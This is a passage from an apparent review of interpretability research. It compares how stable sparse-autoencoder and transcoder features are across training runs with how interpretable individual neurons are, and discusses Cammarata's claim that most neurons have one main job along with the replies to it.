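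### Runs that differ only in their starting weights

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, have different features, which a difference in level of detail can't explain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights.

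The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run might correspond to feature 907 in the other. To match features across runs, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

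Top-k SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features between training runs. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shared only 30 percent. Even with nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a typical run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Unshared features had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned of the first feature.

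Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of features between training runs, as did SAEs with more active features per token. Longer training raised the overlap, which was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many separate minima where training can end up. They regard a dictionary as one useful way among others to divide up the model's activity.

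How much features vary between training runs depends on how one measures it. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2's residual stream and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. These dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones, and the matching rule was looser, so the two studies don't conflict.

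The unstable features, which rarely recurred, were mostly less important than the stable ones. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent. To make up for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

Unstable features also looked more like text-pattern detectors. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions and 11 percent of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of the unstable descriptions and 32 percent of the stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 percent accuracy using only the descriptions. The features most likely to correspond to abstract concepts are therefore more likely to turn up again.

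The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the model's activation space each time. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, as Llama 3.1 8B appears to, and an SAE covers the ring with three features spaced 120 degrees apart. If a second run places its three features halfway between those of the first, each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared even though both sets cover the same ring.

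Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features for the other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can account for the effect, though other causes may contribute in real models.

Their stability measure also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which description scores had failed to do. Heap and colleagues had found that SAEs for random networks can get good description scores. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, but hardly any of the features recurred from run to run. The large group of stable features in the trained model is therefore good evidence that SAEs pick up something the model has learned.

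Some disagreement between SAEs comes from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with a version trained on 500 million tokens. With one design, 2 percent of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. By then, reconstruction was already close to the full version's, and description scores were sometimes higher with less data, so neither measure would have shown that the features were still changing. Some features remain unstable even with more training. In the GPT-2 experiments, their share levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

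Disagreement between runs is a harder objection to answer than feature splitting. "Dog" and "labrador" can both be good concepts, but two different lists produced by the same procedure can't both be the complete list of what the model represents. A feature found in only one run may still match a human category, as the one for Supreme Court citations does, but it is unclear whether the model has a corresponding unit or the SAE just happened to divide the activations that way. This doubt is much smaller for features that recur in nearly every run.

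### Designs meant to give the same answer each time

In a position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how well separate runs agree. They measure agreement by the average similarity of matched features, and reached about 0.80 with top-k SAEs on language-model activity. That average is compatible with the 42 percent figure, though it sounds much better. If 70 percent of features matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.40, the average would be 0.80.

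An SAE's dictionary must be unique, apart from the order and scale of its features, if three conditions hold. The SAE has to reconstruct the data perfectly with exactly k active features, the data has to cover enough combinations of features, and no two different sparse sets of activations can produce the same vector. Real SAEs always leave some reconstruction error, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

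Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if separate runs yield nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same features on each input. They prove that runs with nearly the same dictionary can still activate different features on the same input, because some dictionaries allow more than one equally good sparse description of the same vector.

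They changed the top-k SAE in three steps. First they allowed negative activations, so that one feature can cover two opposite directions. Then they added a penalty that keeps features active on the same input close to right angles. Finally they replaced the encoder with one that refines its answer over five rounds. The table gives the overlap between the features active in two runs on the same input, which is the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The last column gives the average similarity of matched directions.

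| Design | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| And the penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| And the new encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Each SAE has 40 active features per token, so an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. Allowing negative activations clearly helped on Pythia, the real model. The full design almost eliminated the inconsistency between runs on artificial data, but on Pythia it was slightly less consistent than the ordinary SAE, even though it reconstructed the model's activity best. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is the training process, which still reaches different solutions in different runs.

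## Giving neurons a fairer comparison, 2025 and 2026

Most comparisons before 2025 found neurons much harder to interpret than features. Several researchers then argued that those comparisons had measured neurons badly, and ran new ones with corrections. If neurons were about as easy to interpret as features, researchers would have good reason to prefer them, because neurons don't change from one dictionary to the next.

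### Corrections to the way researchers measure neurons

One correction is to measure an MLP layer's hidden units instead of the entries of its compressed output. Marks and colleagues, for example, had counted those output entries as neurons.

Gated neurons can fire in either direction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. The two kinds of context may have little in common. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the words for "who" and "person".

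A study that groups all these firings together will find the neuron polysemantic. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) instead count it as two units, one for each sign of its activation. This seems fair, because an ordinary SAE or transcoder feature can only be active in one direction. Later layers can also distinguish the two cases, because the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes sign.

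Each of the two units has its own input direction. A gated neuron multiplies Swish(gᵢ · x) by uᵢ · x, and Swish hardly changes the gate term when it is large and positive, so

aᵢ ≈ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = ¼[((gᵢ + uᵢ) · x)² − ((gᵢ − uᵢ) · x)²]

The activation is therefore strongly positive when x points along gᵢ + uᵢ and strongly negative when x points along gᵢ − uᵢ. For example, if gᵢ = (1, 0) and uᵢ = (0, 1), the input (3, 3) gives an activation of about 8.6, and (3, −3) gives about −8.6. The input (−3, −3) gives only 0.4, because the gate is closed. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found that the directions that produced strong activations roughly matched this prediction.

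Many earlier studies also compared neurons that are slightly active on almost every token with features that are mostly at zero. Paulo and colleagues reduced this difference with top-k thresholding, which keeps only the k most active neurons on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski also use top-k thresholding, ranking activations by absolute value. If five neurons have activations of 4.1, −3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and k is 2, only the positive unit of the first neuron and the negative unit of the second remain active. They mostly set k between 32 and 128. A fixed activation cutoff would not work across layers because in some models, such as Qwen 3, activations are about ten times as large in late layers as in early ones.

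### Neurons on a benchmark built for SAEs

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Mengyu Ye and colleagues evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for comparing SAEs. They treated each neuron as a feature whose decoder direction is the vector it adds to the residual stream. They also tried keeping only the top 10 neurons per token. They did not count positive and negative firings as separate units. The table gives scores on two of the tests for a middle layer of each model. In the description test, a judge reads a description of a unit and predicts which texts activate it. In the probing test, a simple classifier predicts properties of a text from a few units.

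| Units | Descriptions, Gemma 2 2B | Descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested | 0.854 | not tested |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons, top 10 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a random layer | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

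On the description test, thresholding neurons closed about 85 percent of the gap between them and SAE features in both models. This is hard to reconcile with the result of Paulo and colleagues, who found that thresholded neurons from the same Llama model scored close to chance, far below the model's SAE features.

The test itself may be part of the explanation. In SAEBench, the judge sees 14 texts, only two of which activate the unit. A judge who always answered "no" would score 0.86, which is higher than any of the description scores in the table. A judge might recognise 80 percent of the inactive texts for every unit, but 90 percent of the active texts for features and only 40 percent for neurons. Features would then score 0.85 and neurons 0.60 if half the texts were active, but 0.81 and 0.74 if only two in 14 were. The benchmark can therefore make a large difference look small, so its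 description scores only weakly support the word "nearly" in the title.

The probing scores don't help much either, because a random layer scores higher than the trained layer's thresholded neurons. Neurons clearly beat SAEs on absorption, the problem where a feature for words starting with S doesn't fire on "short". They scored about zero, compared with 0.09 for Gemma's SAE and 0.10 for Llama's. But the random layers also scored close to zero, so a good absorption score doesn't show that units are meaningful.

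A small test is more useful for the question of abstraction. One of the researchers read the ten texts that most activated each of 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, then labeled each unit "superficial" or "conceptual" without knowing where it came from. Superficial units respond to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark, while conceptual units respond to something that spans several tokens, such as a topic or a sentiment.

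| Units (50 of each) | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, top 10 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

This compares the abstractness of neurons and features from the same layer, which the studies of text-pattern features had not done. Nine of the 50 SAE features (18 percent) were conceptual, close to the 17.2 percent that Wang and colleagues found with a different model and a machine judge. About as many of the neurons were conceptual. With 50 units of each kind and one rater, the true shares could easily differ by ten percentage points or more, but these results show no sign of the large advantage that SAE features had in 2023. The transcoder had more units with a recognisable pattern than the SAE, and most of the extra ones were superficial.

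The rater could usually recognise unthresholded neurons, as Jermyn probably could in the first blinded comparison. When asked to guess the origin of each unit, the rater was right for 86 percent of the unthresholded neurons, judging by the size and spread of their activations rather than their meaning. For thresholded neurons and both kinds of learned feature, the rater was right 13 to 28 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance with four options.

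### Circuits of about 200 neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for how the model does a particular task. One argument for learned features was that circuits with too many units are impossible to inspect. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) warned that tracing a computation through densely active MLP layers could produce circuits too large to analyze, and they proposed transcoders as a sparser substitute.

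Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons really need larger circuits, using Llama 3.1 8B and the sentences about verb agreement from Marks and colleagues. The researchers estimated how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the right verb form on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They kept the units with the largest contributions and fixed all the others at their average activation. On new sentences, they then measured

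faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the strength of that preference, and "nothing" means every unit is fixed at its average. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing left and 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. They also tried fixing only the circuit's units, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

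Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP output entries. This closed most of the gap with SAE features, and the rest came from the method for estimating contributions. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which needs a single backward pass through a version of the model with simplified nonlinear parts. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In two Gemma 2 models, hidden units also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and were competitive with SAE features.

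A small circuit makes a computation easier to trace, but it is not by itself evidence that the circuit's units match human concepts. Circuit size measures only how many units are enough for one task. Suppose a neuron fires on both plural subjects and web addresses. The test sentences contain no web addresses, so the neuron can be very useful in the circuit even though it is polysemantic.

A neuron can be important to a circuit even when its automatic description misses what it responds to. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", many automatic descriptions name particular tokens. One of the most important neurons has descriptions that link its positive firings to the Portuguese word "podem" and its negative firings to "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read its examples and found that the negative firings were mostly on plural subjects in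 English. Another neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages, including English abbreviations such as "EVs" and a Russian adjective used in the plural. The category is real, though grammatical, and the automatic description missed it.

A second experiment comes closer to showing neurons that stand for ideas. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. In these tests, the model used the neurons as their labels imply, but the researchers chose them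 for their clear descriptions and left aside more than nine tenths of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied both corrections, separating the signs and thresholding, and compared neurons with transcoder features. They first asked which units better replace the MLP layers when the model runs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had replaced these layers with transcoders and found that thresholded neurons were worse than transcoders at both reproducing a layer's output and preserving the model's predictions.

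Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. After they trained one linear map per layer to correct the thresholded output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, though the reconstruction of each layer's output was still worse. They concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on what the model does. The comparison may favor the neurons, because they trained the map partly to preserve the model's predictions and describe no similar correction for the transcoders.

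To compare how interpretable the units are, they used the sort eval, in which a judge decides which of two units a new text activates. The units came from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When the judge saw the ten texts that activated each unit most, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the ten texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably, while the features' scores held up better.

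So the neurons' advocates are right about strong activations, but the older complaint that neurons are polysemantic still holds for weaker ones. Even a good score on strong activations does not prove that a unit has a single meaning, since a unit with two meanings can pass the sort eval.

In one case, transcoder features were more specific to a concept than individual neurons were. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", "visibility" and "redirect"; another to many colours; and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red", and each was roughly a mixture of these neurons and others like them. For one of them, the best single neuron had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the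 feature's decoder direction, and a combination of four neurons reached 0.85. The prompt does not contain the English word, so the features are not just detectors of its spelling.

Neurons did better than transcoder features on concepts with known labels. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, whose study had not tested neurons, and allowed each classifier a single unit. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models they tested. The gap was small in Llama 3.1 8B (0.856 against 0.845) and larger in Gemma 2 2B (0.851 against 0.780). The advantage shrank when the classifier could use more units. If a researcher wants one ready-made unit that separates happy tweets from unhappy ones, a neuron is likely to be at least as good as a transcoder feature.

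That does not mean the neuron represents happiness. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that a neuron may correlate with a property on the test data but respond most strongly to something else.

### 1,500 two-word phrases

The tasks on which transcoders consistently beat neurons were about recognising bigrams, the same kind of phrase that Gurnee and colleagues had studied in 2023. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test. From a billion tokens of web text they took 1,500 common pairs whose words occur together far more often than chance would predict, as measured by

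log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If each word makes up one token in 10,000 and the pair occurs once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9. The selected pairs had logarithms from 5.3 to 14.3. For each pair, such as "social security", the researchers used 1,600 examples that contained the pair, 800 that contained only the first word and 800 that contained only the second. They looked for the best units in the first six layers.

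In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron in a layer had an average AUC of between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best transcoder feature had between 0.96 and 0.99. Using eight neurons raised the AUC to at least 0.98 in every layer, leaving little room for transcoder features to do better. The difference was much clearer in the ordinary web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The top example contained the pair for 75.6 percent of pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for 0.0 percent when it was a neuron.

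The two measures disagree because the AUC is computed only on the test examples. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on "social security", 0 on either word without the other, and 9 on an unrelated phrase. It separates the test examples perfectly, but someone looking at its strongest activations would not guess that it responds to "social security". Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same thing in the Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" but is most active inside German words.

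This result goes against the idea that neurons detect text patterns while features stand for concepts. A fixed pair of words is a very clear text pattern, and the learned features detect it better than neurons do. No neuron is reserved for a particular phrase, because each responds to too many other things. The dictionary's advantage on this test therefore comes from having fewer meanings per unit, and is not evidence that its features are more abstract.

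Some of the features may still represent more than the phrase. "Social security" also names a concept, and the test did not include paraphrases or translations that could distinguish a feature for the concept from one for the phrase. Kantamneni and colleagues examined only one comparable feature, for "living room", and it did not fire on the French translation of the phrase.

How well features do also depends on how researchers train them. For Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the pair for 21.7 percent of features from a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6 percent of features from an ordinary top-k transcoder, and 0.6 percent of neurons. The two transcoders had similar AUCs. The high figure for Gemma is therefore not typical of all transcoders, although features scored higher than neurons in both models.

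The neurons may have failed because there are too few of them. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, while the transcoder has 262,144 features. Results from Gemma 4 26B-A4B offer some support for this explanation. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, with about 90,000 neurons in total, and uses only a few of the networks on each token. The best of those neurons had the target pair in their top example 20.1 percent of the time, about as often as the features of Qwen's better transcoder. But with only one such model, the effect of having more neurons can't be separated from the effect of the different architecture.

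### Features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of transcoder features, they kept finding near-copies of the same unit in both. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its weights closely match those of one neuron at both ends. In symbols, feature j copies neuron i if

|cos(eⱼ, gᵢ ± uᵢ)| > 0.7 and |cos(dⱼ, wᵢ)| > 0.7

The vector eⱼ is the feature's row in the encoder, dⱼ is its decoder direction, and wᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. The sign in gᵢ ± uᵢ depends on which of the neuron's two units the feature copies. The researchers used 0.6 instead of 0.7 for some of their counts.

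Neuron features are a minority of most dictionaries, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9 percent of one transcoder's features and 63.8 percent of its activations, where each firing of a feature counts as one activation. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the shares were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. At the stricter threshold, and averaged over the second half of the layers, neuron features accounted for more than half of all activations in 7 of 13 public transcoders. The lowest share was 14 percent, in a small Qwen model. Neuron features were usually less common in early layers, where previous work had found the most superposition.

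A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron did under a top-32 threshold. So even where a transcoder copies the neurons' directions, it may improve on them by ignoring the weaker activations that lowered the neurons' scores in the sort eval. But researchers can get part of that improvement by raising the neurons' threshold.

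Neuron features also reappear when training starts from different random weights. The researchers trained pairs of top-k transcoders for the same layer and counted how many features in one run had a close match in the other.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
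| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In every row, more than 90 percent of the neuron features recurred. Of the other features, fewer than one in ten recurred in the smallest dictionary and about one in 90 in the largest. Enlarging the dictionary about thirtyfold only slightly more than doubled the number of features that a second run would also find. This suggests that much of the disagreement between training runs involves features with no counterpart among the neurons.

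The pattern was different for transcoders that use JumpReLU, a function that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the recurring ones were something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these. They could be concepts that the model spreads over several neurons, in which case the JumpReLU transcoder would be finding real structure that is hard to see in individual neurons.

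The researchers also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix describing how small changes in input change the output, with that of the original layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but only 0.05 for all the other features together. Thresholded neurons matched or exceeded the full transcoder in late layers. By this measure, the features that most resemble the layer's computation are those that the model already had as neurons.

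An experiment on addition supports this for one task. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. In one transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the activation space. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched the neurons lowered it to 75.2 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Those 24 evidently matter in combination with the rest, since removing all 87 lowered accuracy far more than removing the 63. The researchers, however, regard the 24 as products of incomplete training.

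These results concern transcoders and may apply less to SAEs. A transcoder has the same input and output as the MLP layer it imitates, so copying the layer's neurons is a natural way to lower its training loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer. Even with a looser threshold of 0.5, neuron features supplied only 19.2 percent of activations. However, 83 percent of the neuron features recurred in the other SAE, compared with 1.2 percent of the remaining features. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test SAEs trained on the residual stream, where a vector combines the outputs of many layers and a feature often has no single neuron to copy. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and much of the other evidence for abstract features come from residual stream SAEs.

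## The claim that most neurons have one main job, and the replies

Researchers built SAEs and transcoders because they believed that neurons were too mixed to interpret directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that this belief, which he had helped establish, was mistaken. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with Chris Olah and others, presented the best-known polysemantic neurons in an image model. In 2023 he started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2, and only about 1.7 percent of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the early examples, and that most neurons in current models do something a person can describe. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

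### Cats, cars and the letter V

The early examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which looked like two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. According to a Chinese press account of the essay (高, 2026, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*), Cammarata now interprets the neuron as a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and other round objects push its activation below zero.

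The older interpretation relied on feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The network's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not they help activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the algorithm stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what makes the neuron's activation most negative.

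If the new reading is right, the neuron has one meaning, but it is less abstract than the object categories "cat" and "car". A V is an arrangement of lines, roughly comparable to a fixed string of letters in text.

The other famous example is a circuit in which a neuron for cars feeds into several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah had inferred that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, his team used AI agents to trace the circuit and cut its connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

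All this weakens the case for superposition in one image model. The evidence from language models is separate, and some of it is harder to reinterpret this way. For example, one neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and it is difficult to see what the two have in common.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. He took an InceptionV1 layer with 480 neurons, chosen because all information has to pass through it, cut it to 10 neurons and retrained the network from scratch. 高 reports that each of the ten covered a broader range of related shapes, rather than the mix of unrelated things you would expect if networks combine them when they run out of neurons. For instance, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Cammarata saw much the same in versions of the network that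 differed 300-fold in size, where a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car and a large one has several neurons for particular cars.

I find this less decisive than it looks. Unrelated properties can share a neuron well only when they are rare, and curves appear throughout most photographs. So the superposition hypothesis would not predict much mixing of unrelated curves and circles in this layer, however few neurons it had. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in language models for two-word phrases, which are far rarer than curves.

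Cammarata has a better argument, based on the last layer of InceptionV1. Almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. So some of the difficulty researchers had in interpreting neurons in early networks may have come from designs that nobody uses any more.

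### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Many neurons in language models respond to several things. To explain this without superposition, Cammarata proposes recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and during training comes to respond to related ones, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

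Each step makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy". But the two ends of the chain share neither spelling nor meaning, so someone who saw only those would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata argues that the combination isn't arbitrary. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker property than responding to one concept. A unit for the concept of DIY would fire on "do it yourself" and the Spanish "bricolaje" but ignore other words that contain "iy", whereas this neuron responds partly to a text pattern and partly to something more abstract.

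This kind of explanation can also explain too much. In 高's account, another of Cammarata's illustrations goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. With that many links allowed, a person could probably connect almost any two subjects. Even without being allowed to use such chains, both annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found a pattern in 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

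The order of the steps makes the idea testable. If the neuron grew as described, it should fire on "iy" but not yet on "do it yourself" in copies of the model saved early in training. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow over training and that the idea holds up wherever he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them begin responding to neighbouring features. A useful control would be to mix up the inputs of different neurons and see how often people (or models) could invent an equally convincing chain.

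### What the 90 percent counts

The essay's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These results are much more favorable to neurons than Anthropic's blinded rating in 2023, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, but the models and the standards are different.

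Counting poles separately is reasonable for gated neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski had also argued, but the 90 percent figure then applies to poles rather than neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Each of those neurons could still have two quite different jobs, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds, more weakly, to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. He reports that including weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a neuron uninterpretable.

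Even how a researcher sets the cutoff matters. Suppose a pole fires 1,000 times, with a maximum activation of 10. It exceeds 5 only 20 times, always on the *Titanic*, and the other 980 firings are on ships, engines and other things from the 1910s. A researcher who keeps activations above half the maximum sees 20 examples and one job, while one who keeps the top tenth of firings sees 100 examples, 80 of them of something else. Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's own range and is wary of a standard rule for all of them, which is defensible but makes the estimate hard for anyone else to reproduce.

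Whether a neuron has one main job also depends on what counts as one job. Closely related idioms in two languages could count as one or two. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's firings looked unrelated until the researchers noticed that the word "boat" often came next. Their tool had examined only the text before each firing. Here, as with the neuron that promotes "John", looking at what the neuron predicts merges several apparent meanings into one.

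Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact number, which he included because early reviewers felt lost without one. He says that in the small samples he has examined more closely, about 97 percent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. "Not an arbitrary mixture" is a weaker standard than "one main job", since the "iy" neuron would easily meet it.

The essay got a mixed reception. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, in which Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable"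 too loosely. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field understands less than 0.01 percent of the best models' internals.

Hilton's figure and the 90 percent can both be roughly right, because someone could know the usual job of each neuron without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce a single word. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

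### Testing the descriptions

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which small networks, or experts, process each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model, its loss rose by 2.9 percent. A later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that the chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total, and that the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated.

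A 2.9 percent rise in loss is small but not negligible. A loss of 2.00, for example, would become 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct next token would fall by about 6 percent on a typical token. The experiment shows that the model can mostly do without weak activations, which matters because strong ones are easier to interpret. But a layer of thoroughly polysemantic neurons could be just as sparse if only a few of them fired strongly at a time.

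Tigges and colleagues therefore looked separately at how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons activate the neuron and which later neurons use its output in a range of contexts, then grouped contexts with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

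A mode is defined mainly by how the neuron works inside the network, and only secondarily by how similar the texts are. Two unrelated subjects could therefore share a mode if the same neurons process both, and one subject could be split between two modes. To find out whether a neuron matches a human concept, a researcher would still have to check whether the texts in its main mode share a concept.

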